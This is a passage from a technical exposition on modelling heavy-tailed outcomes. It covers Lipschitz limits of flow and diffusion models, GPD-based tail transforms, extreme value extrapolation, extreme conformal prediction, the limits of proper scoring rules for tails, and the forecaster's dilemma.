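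The result carries over to models that integrate a velocity field. If v is Lipschitz in y with constant K, the distance between two solutions grows at a rate of at most K times that distance, and so by a factor of at most e^K over one unit of time. The map from noise to outcome is therefore Lipschitz with L = e^K. A diffusion sampler that injects fresh Gaussian noise at every step depends on many draws instead of one, but its output still grows at most linearly in them. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, notes that networks made of linear layers and standard activations such as ReLU or tanh are Lipschitz, so the theorem applies to most diffusion denoisers.

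### Can a large L make up for it?

A map with a large enough Lipschitz constant L can still match a heavy tail over a finite range. The ideal map from Gaussian noise to a target sends each z to the level that the target exceeds with the same probability that the noise exceeds z. For a pure power law, this map grows roughly like e^(ξz²/2), so its slope is unbounded overall but bounded on any finite range.

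For a Student-t with ν = 3 and variance one, the outcome exceeded once in a thousand draws is 5.9. The ideal map from a standard normal z reaches it at z = 3.1, where the map's slope is 6.8. The outcome exceeded once in a million draws is 60, which the map reaches at z = 4.8 with a slope of 98. A flow with Lipschitz constant L = 7 can therefore imitate the Student-t across a thousand observations, and one with L = 100 can do so across a million. A neural network can attain either slope.

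A flow's fit to a heavy tail fails soon after the data end. Suppose a flow matches the Student-t exactly up to 5.9, and beyond that its map is a straight line with a slope of 6.8. Its probability of exceeding 12 is about a quarter of the true one, and its probability of exceeding 30 is too low by a factor of about 500,000. With a million observations the straight line might start at 60, but the probability of exceeding 600 would still be too low by a factor of about 10^15.

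So a large L is enough for estimating a 99% value-at-risk from thousands of observations, but it doesn't help at levels beyond the largest observation. Real outcomes often have an upper limit too, so a power law must fail somewhere. But the flow's cut-off falls where its slope stops growing, which is unrelated to how large a flood or a loss can physically be.

### Heavy-tailed noise at the start

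The most direct fix is to change the noise distribution. Jaini and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a Student-t and learn its degrees of freedom ν together with the map. If the map and its inverse are both Lipschitz, the outcome's shape parameter is exactly 1/ν.

Sharing one ν across all noise dimensions is a problem when a model predicts several outcomes with different tails, such as river flow and temperature. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that noise with the same tail in every direction yields outcomes with the same property, and instead gives each noise dimension its own ν.

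Using a separate ν for each coordinate helps only if the layers do not mix coordinates. The sum of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed variable is heavy-tailed, so a layer that mixes coordinates can spread the heaviest tail to all of them. Marginal tail-adaptive flows therefore estimate each ν before training and keep the Gaussian and heavy-tailed coordinates separate throughout the flow.

In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) argue against heavy-tailed noise altogether, because it exposes the networks inside the flow to extreme inputs. A weight's gradient is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. In the simplest case, a model predicts y as wz and minimises squared error, so the gradient is 2z(wz − y), which contains a z² term. If z is Student-t with ν degrees of freedom, squaring it doubles its ξ. Unless w is already correct, the gradient has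 infinite variance when ν is 4 or less and infinite mean absolute value when ν is 2 or less. One extreme draw can then outweigh the rest of the batch in a training step.

To test this, Hickling and Prangle trained small networks to predict an outcome equal to one of 100 Student-t inputs (with ν degrees of freedom) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the best achievable mean squared error is 1. With ReLU activations, the median test error over five runs was 1.15 at ν = 30, 1.60 at ν = 2 and 336 at ν = 1. Sigmoid activations did far worse at ν = 1. Squared error is a harsh measure here, because when ν is 2 or less, even a tiny error in the fitted slope makes the expected squared error infinite. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks handle extreme inputs badly than that unstable gradients are the reason.

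### A tail transform at the end

Hickling and Prangle's alternative keeps Gaussian noise and an ordinary flow, and adds one last layer that is not Lipschitz. With s for the sign of z, the layer is

R(z) = μ + σ · (s/ξ) · [erfc(|z|/√2)^(−ξ) − 1]

Here μ and σ > 0 set the location and scale, and ξ > 0 can take different values for positive and negative z. The complementary error function is written erfc, and erfc(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds |z| in absolute value.

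This is why Gaussian input gives a GPD tail. If Z is a standard Gaussian, U = erfc(|Z|/√2) is uniform between 0 and 1. For positive Z, the output exceeds μ + σy exactly when U is below (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ). Half of all draws are positive, so

P(R > μ + σy) = ½(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)

which is half the GPD survival function. During training the data pass through the inverse of R first, which compresses extreme outcomes before they reach any network.

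The forecast's shape parameter can differ from the ξ in the formula. Hickling and Prangle show that it is ξτ² if the earlier layers produce a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. This is because R grows roughly like e^(ξz²/2), so exceeding a high level y requires z² to be at least about (2/ξ) log y. The probability of that is roughly e^(−z²/(2τ²)), or y^(−1/(ξτ²)). An earlier layer that stretches the tails by 20% therefore raises the shape parameter from 0.33 to 0.48. Determining the model's tail therefore requires checking the slope of the whole flow far from the centre, even if ξ was estimated separately and fixed before training.

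The transform also has no setting that leaves a Gaussian tail unchanged, so for light-tailed outcomes Hickling and Prangle set ξ to 0.001, which is close enough for most purposes. R changes the centre of the distribution as well as the tail, so the earlier layers have to compensate.

### GPD marginals and tail annealing

COMET flows, which McDonald, Tan and Luo proposed in 2022, fit the distribution of each variable before training the flow, using a smoothed histogram for the centre and a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for each tail. To generate a sample, the flow turns Gaussian noise into a value z for each variable. A logistic function converts z into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the quantile function of the variable's fitted distribution converts that probability into an outcome.

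This looks as if it must produce a GPD tail, but Hickling and Prangle prove that it does not. For large z, the logistic function leaves a probability of about e^(−z) above it, and the GPD quantile at that level is about e^(ξz)/ξ. The outcome therefore exceeds y when z exceeds roughly (1/ξ) log(ξy). To get a power law, z would need an exponential tail, because e^(−(1/ξ) log y) equals y^(−1/ξ). A flow that grows linearly gives z a tail no heavier than Gaussian. If that tail has standard deviation τ, then

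P(Y > y) ≈ exp(−(log y)² / (2ξ²τ²))

apart from factors that matter less. This is a lognormal-type tail with ξ = 0, whatever ξ the GPD had. Replacing the logistic function with the Gaussian cumulative distribution would remove the mismatch for standard Gaussian z, and this is close to what the tail transform does.

Pachebat's tail annealing replaces an outcome y with sign(y) · log(1 + |y|), trains an ordinary flow-matching model on the result, and reverses the transform after sampling. A power law with shape ξ becomes an exponential tail on this scale, since P(log Y > x) = e^(−x/ξ). The method transforms only outcomes that look heavy-tailed, meaning their estimated ξ is above 1/4.

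The name refers to how the tail changes along the path from data to noise. Mixing log Y₀ with Gaussian noise, in proportions 1 − t and t, amounts to raising a large Y₀ to the power 1 − t and multiplying the result by a lognormal variable. The power has shape parameter (1 − t)ξ, so the tail fades gradually, with its shape parameter falling from ξ to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1.

Pachebat presents the method as a way around the Lipschitz theorem, which is right for producing a heavy tail but not for producing a power law. A Lipschitz velocity network still produces a Gaussian-type tail on the log scale, and reversing the logarithm turns this into a lognormal-type tail, much as in COMET flows. Working on the log scale does make the ideal map far less steep. At the one-in-a-million level of the Student-t with ν = 3, its slope is about 1.6 on the log scale, compared with 98 on the original scale.

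The table shows how much this matters. Each flow matches the Student-t exactly up to 5.9 standard deviations, a value that one outcome in a thousand exceeds, and is linear beyond that point on the scale where it operates. The COMET flow's final step also uses the exact distribution of the outcome.

| Probability of exceeding | Student-t target | Plain Lipschitz flow | COMET flow | Log-scale flow |
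|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 127,000 | 1 in 68 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 520,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10^28 | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 18 million |

At ten times the level where the data run out, COMET and log-scale flows underestimate the probability of extreme events by a factor of roughly 7 to 18. An error of this size may be tolerable, which helps explain why both do well in benchmarks despite having ξ = 0. The error is always an underestimate, and it keeps growing further out.

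### Heavy-tailed starts for diffusion models

In one common kind of diffusion model, the noisy outcome is Y₀ + σZ, where Z is Gaussian and σ grows with each step. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) points out that if Y₀ is heavy-tailed, the noisy outcome stays heavy-tailed at every finite σ. A sampler that starts from a Gaussian therefore starts with tails that are too light.

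Even with a perfect network, denoising largely preserves the tail of the starting distribution. Far from the centre, the density of the noisy outcomes is proportional to y^(−1/ξ−1), so the score is −(1/ξ + 1)/y. This shrinks towards zero as y grows, so the sampler barely moves points that far out.

Several earlier models replace the Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise, such as a Student-t, throughout the process. Fassina and colleagues consider the evidence for them limited to specific settings and their theory incomplete. Their own design keeps the Gaussian noising steps but learns the starting distribution:

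1. Add Gaussian noise to the data until the distribution appears to have a single peak.
2. Train a normalizing flow with Student-t noise on these noisy outcomes.
3. To sample, draw a starting point from the flow and let the diffusion model remove the remaining noise.

The flow provides the tail, and its task is easier because the added noise has smoothed away fine detail. The diffusion model then restores that detail. The flow still needs a suitable tail, so the designer again has to choose between heavy-tailed noise and a final transform.

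### What the 2026 convergence guarantee leaves open

Fassina and colleagues also prove that flows can learn heavy-tailed targets. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, this time averaging log(p/q) over outcomes from the true density p and not from the model's density q. Let p̂ be the flow that maximises the likelihood of n observations and p* the best flow in the family. With high probability, for any γ > 0,

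KL(p, p̂) ≤ 2(1 + γ) KL(p, p*) + C(1 + 1/γ) · kD log(n) log(nk) / √n

Here k is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and D reflects how much the flows' tails can differ from the target's. If the family contains the target, the first term is zero and the error vanishes as n grows. Otherwise the first term remains no matter how large n is.

The theorem requires D to be finite, which is an assumption about the target and the flows together, although the abstract describes the result as free of assumptions about the target's tail. Suppose the target follows a power law. If the flows also have power-law tails, log(p/q) grows like log y, which has an exponential tail, so D can be finite even if every flow has the wrong ξ. If the flows have Gaussian tails, log(p/q) grows like y² and D is infinite. The theorem can therefore apply if the designer has already chosen a power-law family, but not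 if they have chosen a light-tailed one.

Fassina and colleagues do not calculate D for a power-law target either. The explicit bound in the "Heavy tail case" part of their appendix assumes data with at most exponential tails. The other factors are also large. For a tiny flow with 1,000 parameters and a million observations, k log(n) log(nk)/√n is 286 before multiplying by D and C. The theorem also concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, which gradient descent may not find.

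The more basic limitation is the KL divergence, which averages over outcomes and so gives rare ones little weight. Fassina and colleagues rule out a Gaussian start for heavy-tailed data because its KL divergence would be infinite, but this is true only if the variance is infinite, which requires ξ of at least 1/2. For the Student-t with ν = 3, the KL divergence to a Gaussian with the same variance is only 0.19, although the Gaussian understates the chance of exceeding six standard deviations by a factor of almost a million.

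Even a very small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate tail estimates. If an event has a true probability of one in a million, a model can underestimate it by a factor of e^1000 and still have a KL divergence of only 0.001. A model can also overestimate the tail. Mixing 0.1% of a Cauchy distribution, which has ξ = 1, into a perfect model adds at most about 0.001 to the KL divergence but makes the expected shortfall infinite. A KL divergence of 0.001 does guarantee that every predicted probability is within 0.022 of the true one, but that bound is too loose to be useful for a one-in-a-million event.

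## What a finite sample can establish about a tail

A sample that contains no example of an event still limits how probable the event can be, but only loosely. A forecaster who wants a tighter limit has to assume something about how the tail behaves where there are no data.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

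(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, and a single failure in n trials raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n. Better analysis of the same record can't help much, because a system with a failure rate of 2/n has a 14% chance of a clean record.

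The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under conditions similar to those of use. A thousand flood forecasts made during the same two storms, for example, have an effective sample size closer to two than to a thousand.

By the same reasoning, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a new outcome exceeding the largest of n observations is at most about 3/n. But the sample alone puts no limit on how large that outcome could be.

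### When conformal intervals become infinite

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate. In its most common form, the forecaster sets aside n calibration examples not used to train the model and computes a score for each, such as the amount by which the outcome exceeded the prediction. For an allowed error rate α, the forecaster sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval for a new input contains every outcome whose score would be no larger than the chosen score.

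The guarantee needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so it exceeds the largest calibration score with probability 1/(n + 1). If α is smaller than this, the required rank is n + 1, which no calibration score has, so the interval becomes infinite. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes such an interval as valid but of no practical use. With a thousand calibration examples, a 99.9% interval can be finite, but a 99.95% interval is infinite.

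Even the 99.9% guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. If the interval ends at the largest calibration score, the probability that its true miss rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^n. As before, this means that 5% of calibration samples produce an interval that misses more than 3/n of the time. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so all the misses could occur during storms.

### The assumption behind extrapolation

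Without further assumptions, no method can do better. Suppose one outcome in 100,000 comes from a separate mechanism that causes losses a hundred times larger than any other. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no outcomes from that mechanism, and would then look exactly like a sample drawn without it.

Extreme value theory assumes that the tail settles into a regular shape as the threshold u rises. Formally, there must be a shape parameter ξ and a scale σ(u) for which

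P(X − u > xσ(u) | X > u) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)

as u approaches the largest possible outcome, or infinity if there isn't one. The right side is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. There are exceptions, including the Poisson distribution and any distribution whose survival function falls as slowly as 1/log x.

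The GPD appears because its shape stays the same when the threshold rises. If excesses over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, then excesses over a higher threshold u + d follow a GPD with the same ξ and scale σ + ξd. Any limiting shape must have this property, because the threshold is already rising to the limit and raising it further does not change the shape. Apart from degenerate cases, only the GPD has this property.

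The theorem doesn't establish how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. It also doesn't exclude the separate mechanism in the example above. A distribution with that mechanism may satisfy the theorem's condition but have a ξ that becomes visible only at levels higher than any in the sample.

### Extrapolating to a one-in-a-million event

Suppose k of n observations exceed u. The probability of exceeding a higher level x is then about (k/n)(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for x gives the extreme quantile:

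x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(k/(np))^ξ − 1]

Suppose we fit a GPD by maximum likelihood to the largest 100 of 10,000 observations and get σ = 1 and ξ = 0.3. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.13, where k = 100 is the number of observations fitted. The table shows how much an error of that size matters for a one-in-a-million event, which is a hundred times rarer than the rarest event a sample of 10,000 typically contains.

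| ξ | Excess with a one-in-a-million probability | Probability of an excess above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (one standard error below) | 22 | 2 in 100 million |
| 0.30 (the estimate) | 50 | 1 in a million |
| 0.43 (one standard error above) | 120 | 7 in a million |

The probability of an excess above 50 varies by a factor of 400 within one standard error of the estimate of ξ. Within two standard errors, the one-in-a-million excess ranges from 11 to about 310. The scale σ is also uncertain, but samples that lead to an overestimate of ξ tend to lead to an underestimate of σ. Allowing for both uncertainties slightly narrows the one-standard-error range for the one-in-a-million excess, to between 23 and 105.

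This range would be uncomfortably wide for an engineer building a levee, but it is much narrower than the sample alone could support. If the GPD holds above the threshold, estimating the one-in-a-million probability to within a factor of two, at one standard error, takes roughly 120,000 observations. Counting exceedances directly takes about two million, or roughly seventeen times as many.

### Choosing the threshold

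As with the tail share in a spliced head, a lower threshold reduces the variance of the fit but adds bias. The theory assumes that k, the number of observations above the threshold, grows without limit as the sample size n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero. This gives little guidance on choosing k for a sample of 10,000 observations.

A lognormal outcome illustrates the trade-off. Its shape parameter ξ is zero, but it looks like a power law at any level a sample can reach. If its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true one-in-a-million level is 116. An idealised fit uses a GPD that matches the height and slope of the lognormal density at a chosen threshold.

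| Observations used, out of 10,000 | Apparent ξ | Standard error | Estimated one-in-a-million level | Range at one standard error in ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 213 | 152 to 303 |
| Largest 100 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 147 | 76 to 320 |

Using 1,000 exceedances gives a narrower error range than using 100, but only the wider range contains the true value. The standard error doesn't include the bias in either case, because its formula assumes the GPD is exact above the threshold. Bias can also go in the other direction. A Gaussian matched in the same way at its 99% level has an apparent ξ of −0.13, which implies a maximum possible outcome, although a Gaussian has none.

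### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues use the GPD to produce finite conformal intervals at error rates below 1/(n + 1). For outcomes where only high values are dangerous, the method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the 1 − α quantile for each input, using a method designed for extreme quantiles.
2. On n separate calibration examples, compute each score as the outcome minus the predicted quantile.
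3. Fit a GPD to the highest scores and calculate a confidence interval for an extreme quantile of the scores.
4. Add the upper end of this confidence interval to each new predicted quantile.

The fourth step uses the upper end of the confidence interval because the best estimate of an extreme quantile is too low for many samples. Suppose the interval covers the 1 − α₁ quantile with probability at least 1 − α₂. When it does, a new score falls below the interval's upper end with probability at least 1 − α₁. Overall coverage is therefore at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), and setting α₁ and α₂ to α/2 gives at least 1 − α.

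The proof assumes that the confidence interval has its stated coverage. For α = 1 in 100,000, the interval must fail at most once in 200,000 samples to contain a quantile that one score in 200,000 exceeds. With 1,000 calibration examples and a threshold at the 95% level, the forecaster must calculate this interval from the 50 scores above the threshold. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and that this is unavoidable beyond the range of the data.

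Their simulations suggest that the method often works when the GPD assumption is sound. They generated outcomes with Student-t noise, whose degrees of freedom varied from 3 to 10 depending on the input, and tried error rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. When the first step used the true quantiles, confidence intervals based on the profile likelihood reached the target coverage on average in every scenario. Using the GPD's best estimate instead often gave coverage below the target when samples were small and error rates were strict. However, the profile likelihood calculation had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions in the hardest setting, with 1,000 calibration examples.

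Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the Aare river in Bern, calibrating on 10 years of data and testing on the next 38. At the 99.99% level, where ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, theirs were finite, and the flow exceeded them less often than the 1.4 times expected. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if days were independent, a method with twice the nominal miss rate would still have a 23% chance of at most one miss. The test also stops in 1999 because the distribution of the data changed sharply after that. Weighting the calibration examples can correct for seasons, but it can't supply extremes from a regime missing from the calibration data.

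### Why proper scores cannot separate tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecaster cannot, in general, avoid choosing a tail by training a flexible model on a proper score to learn the tail from the data.

Let G be the true distribution and H any distribution with a heavier tail. Consider a forecast F that mixes them, F = (1 − λ)G + λH, where λ is small. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes come from G, with lower scores being better. The proof takes three steps:

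1. If outcomes came from F, then F would be the best forecast, so S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F).
2. An outcome from F comes from G with probability 1 − λ and from H with probability λ. The inequality therefore becomes (1 − λ)S(F, G) + λS(F, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).
3. If outcomes came from H, then H would be the best forecast, so S(F, H) ≥ S(H, H).

Combining these and rearranging gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

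The left side is the penalty for forecasting F instead of the truth. The bracket on the right does not depend on λ, so if it is finite, the penalty shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, H dominates the mixture far enough out in the tail, so F has the shape parameter of H rather than that of G.

For example, suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1, and the forecast mixes it with a GPD (ξ = 1/2, σ = 1) that has weight λ = 0.001. The forecast overstates the probability of an outcome above 20 by a factor of 4,000. Its expected CRPS is worse than the best possible value of 0.5 by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, and it would take about 37 million outcomes for the difference to reach two standard errors. With the log score, about 100,000 outcomes would be enough. But for any given sample size, a small enough λ makes the difference undetectable with the log score too.

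The mixing argument covers only tails that are too heavy, but a tail that is too light can worsen the expected log score just as little. Suppose the true distribution has a GPD tail with ξ = 1/3 above its 99.9% level, and a forecast replaces that tail with an exponential one that has the same mean excess. The expected log score worsens by only 0.00007, but the forecast understates the probability of exceeding that level by more than 30 times the mean excess by a factor of more than two billion.

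Asking a forecaster to report ξ directly does not help. Let H have a heavier tail than G, and let outcomes come from the mixture (1 − λ)G + λH. Suppose some score gave its best expected value only to the correct ξ, whatever the distribution. G's ξ would then score better at λ = 0, and H's ξ would score better at λ = 1. The difference between their expected scores is linear in λ, so the two must tie somewhere in between. But H's ξ is correct at every λ above zero, so a tie there is impossible and no such score exists. Brehmer and Strokorb show more generally that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved quantities that can be scored determines ξ. No score works for expected shortfall alone either, but one does if the forecaster also reports value-at-risk.

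*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows by the same inequality that using many scores at once does not solve the problem. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than G, some score in a collection imposes a penalty of at least ε. This must hold for F at every λ, so for some score in the collection the bracket must be at least ε(1 − λ)/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. For scores such as the CRPS, whose penalty is the same when truth and forecast are swapped, the collection therefore gives every forecast with too heavy a tail an unbounded worst-case penalty, so it could identify a perfect tail but not rank two imperfect ones.

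The theorem applies to families that are closed under mixing, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. The GPD and Student-t families are not closed in this way, which is why maximum likelihood can estimate ξ within them. By choosing such a family, the designer excludes distributions that agree with the data but differ beyond the observed range. A flexible model trained on likelihood or CRPS does not exclude these distributions, so two versions of it can have nearly the same loss and very different tails. Which version training produces then depends on the architecture, the starting weights and when training stopped. Giving extreme outcomes more weight in the score can make some errors easier to detect, but the theorem still applies to any proper weighted score.

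Users often want a high quantile or an expected shortfall rather than ξ itself. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that scoring may still work for these users, because suitable scores exist for both quantities. But a score that identifies the 99.99% quantile in expectation can do so in a sample only if enough outcomes fall near that quantile.

### Accurate surrogates with wrong failure probabilities

Engineers face a related problem when a realistic simulation is too slow to run millions of times. They train a surrogate, a fast approximation to the simulation, and count how often the surrogate predicts failure. In *Efficient estimation of failure probability*, Li shows that this can give wrong results no matter how accurate the surrogate is.

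For example, suppose the load on a component is a standard Gaussian Z, and the component fails when Z exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. A surrogate reproduces the load exactly up to 4.7 and returns 4.7 for anything higher. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.0003, which would look excellent in a validation report, but it estimates the failure probability as zero.

Only errors that move an input across the failure boundary affect the count, and the average error barely depends on them. A guaranteed maximum error would be more useful than an average. If the surrogate were within 0.1 of the true load everywhere, the true failure probability would lie between the surrogate's probabilities of exceeding 4.85 and 4.65. For a surrogate with a standard Gaussian output, that range is 0.6 to 1.7 in a million.

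Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, measured the effect of where a surrogate's training points lie. Their test function has two inputs and four separate failure regions. Its failure probability, estimated from a billion direct evaluations, is 1.21 in a million. They trained neural surrogates in stages, using an adaptive sampler to generate candidate inputs progressively closer to failure.

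Choosing training points near the estimated failure boundary and spreading them out gave an average estimate of 1.24 in a million over 50 runs, with about 190 evaluations of the true function per run. Picking points at random from the same kind of candidate pool gave an average of 0.76 in a million, with about 210 evaluations per run. The random method's average was more than a third too low despite the slightly larger number of evaluations, and its estimates varied nearly five times as much between runs.

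This remedy requires choosing an input and observing its true outcome. An engineer can do this with a simulator, but a forecaster who has only a historical record of floods cannot.

Some surrogates have guarantees, but only under strict conditions. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, point out that a small absolute error is of little interest when the probability itself is tiny. An error of one in 100,000, for example, is ten times a one-in-a-million risk. For a class of physical equations solved on a grid, they prove an error bound that shrinks along with a standard approximation to the failure probability. The proof needs a uniform limit on the model's error and a convex failure region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities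 of rare events with surrogates*, reviews the wider field and concludes that most surrogate methods still lack guarantees suitable for certifying critical systems. Many have proofs that the estimate converges as the number of simulations grows, but this helps little when each simulation takes a lot of computing time.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every estimate so far is conditional on an argument: that the trials were independent, that the GPD holds above the threshold, or that the surrogate is accurate near the boundary. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens when the argument may be flawed. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is

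P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the event would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if the argument were wrong. The probability that the argument is wrong and the event happens is then 1 in 10 million, so the total risk is about a hundred times the calculated one. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only 1%.

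The flaw could lie in the underlying theory, the expert's model of the problem, or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues distinguish such flaws from ordinary uncertainty about models and parameters, which an analyst can include in the calculation. For example, averaging over ten candidate values of ξ does not correct a mistake that all ten calculations share.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) for such a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number as an overall risk. If the chance of an error in the reasoning is even one in a billion, the risk of disaster given an error must be below 10^(−31) for the overall risk to stay below 10^(−40).

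This doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be tiny for unrelated reasons. But someone has to estimate this probability, usually with much less evidence than went into the original calculation. A second argument helps if it rests on different premises. In the example above, two arguments that each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong would both be wrong once in a million cases. Even if the risk in those cases were 1 in 10,000, they would add only 1 in 10 billion to the total, so the stated one in a billion would stand.

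This problem seriously affects extrapolated tail probabilities, because few people would put the chance of a wrong tail assumption as low as 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, the fitted GPD gave an excess above 50 a probability of one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the GPD fails beyond the data, and an excess above 50 would then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total probability is about 6 in a million. About five-sixths of that total comes from a judgment about the assumption rather than from the fit.

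### When the prior decides the tail

A Bayesian would express such judgments as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters chosen before seeing the data. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for catastrophic losses the prior can determine the answer no matter how much data arrives. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

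A simplified version needs only a Gaussian variable Y with mean zero and unknown variance v. Let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of next year's consumption to this year's. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit next year is then worth e^(−ηY) times as much as a unit today, ignoring any discount for time. If v were known, the expected value of this factor would be e^(η²v/2).

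If v is unknown and has an inverse-gamma prior, the predictive distribution is a Student-t, as with the regression heads discussed earlier. The posterior probability of a very large v falls as a power of v, while e^(η²v/2) grows exponentially, so its expected value is infinite. More data make the posterior probability fall faster, but it still falls as a power of v for any finite sample, so the expected value remains infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future.

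The expected value is infinite only because the posterior allows variances that no one believes in. One example is a posterior with 50 degrees of freedom, a typical standard deviation of 2% a year and η = 2. The expected value is about 1.001 if the prior rules out standard deviations above 10 on the log scale, but more than 10^36 if it rules out only those above 14. A standard deviation of 10 would mean that consumption routinely changes by a factor of 22,000 within a year. No record of economic growth can help an economist choose between these two caps.

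The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck, in a 2011 symposium with both of them, argued that if this value has a ceiling, the amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe is finite. A light-tailed distribution can then justify paying more than a heavy-tailed one, because it may put more probability on losses that are severe but not extreme.

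These replies make the expected loss finite by putting a ceiling on the value of consumption, but someone has to choose that ceiling. Weitzman (2011) answered in the same symposium that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particular formulation. That weaker position survives the objections, because if most of the expected loss comes from outcomes far beyond the data, its size still depends on the prior and the ceiling.

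## Testing a predicted tail against outcomes

No proper score can reliably identify the correct tail, but outcomes can still show that a predicted tail is wrong. A forecaster with thousands of past predictive distributions can count how often outcomes exceeded a high level, measure by how much, and compare both with the forecasts. The first difficulty is choosing which cases to examine.

### Judging forecasts only by the disasters

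People tend to examine forecasts after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 after prosecutors blamed them for not warning the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

The statistical equivalent is to keep only the cases with extreme outcomes and compute the average error on those. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this rewards exaggeration. In their simulation, each outcome is Gaussian with variance 2/3 around a mean μ, and μ itself varies from case to case with variance 1/3. Three forecasters compete:

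- The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution.
- The unconditional forecaster doesn't know μ and always issues a standard Gaussian, which is the distribution of all outcomes pooled.
- The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

The table gives their average scores, where lower is better. The last column uses a weighted score that the next part of this section explains.

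| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on the top 5% of outcomes, even though it is by far the worst overall. An extreme outcome usually results from both a high μ and bad luck, and no forecaster can predict the luck. Among cases with outcome y, μ averages only y/3. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, so the perfect forecaster's mean is about 1.4 too low on these cases, while the extremist's is only about 1.1 too high.

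Scoring forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes ranks them the same way as multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. If the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score then has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). This rewards forecasters for assigning all probability to extreme outcomes, however rare those outcomes are.

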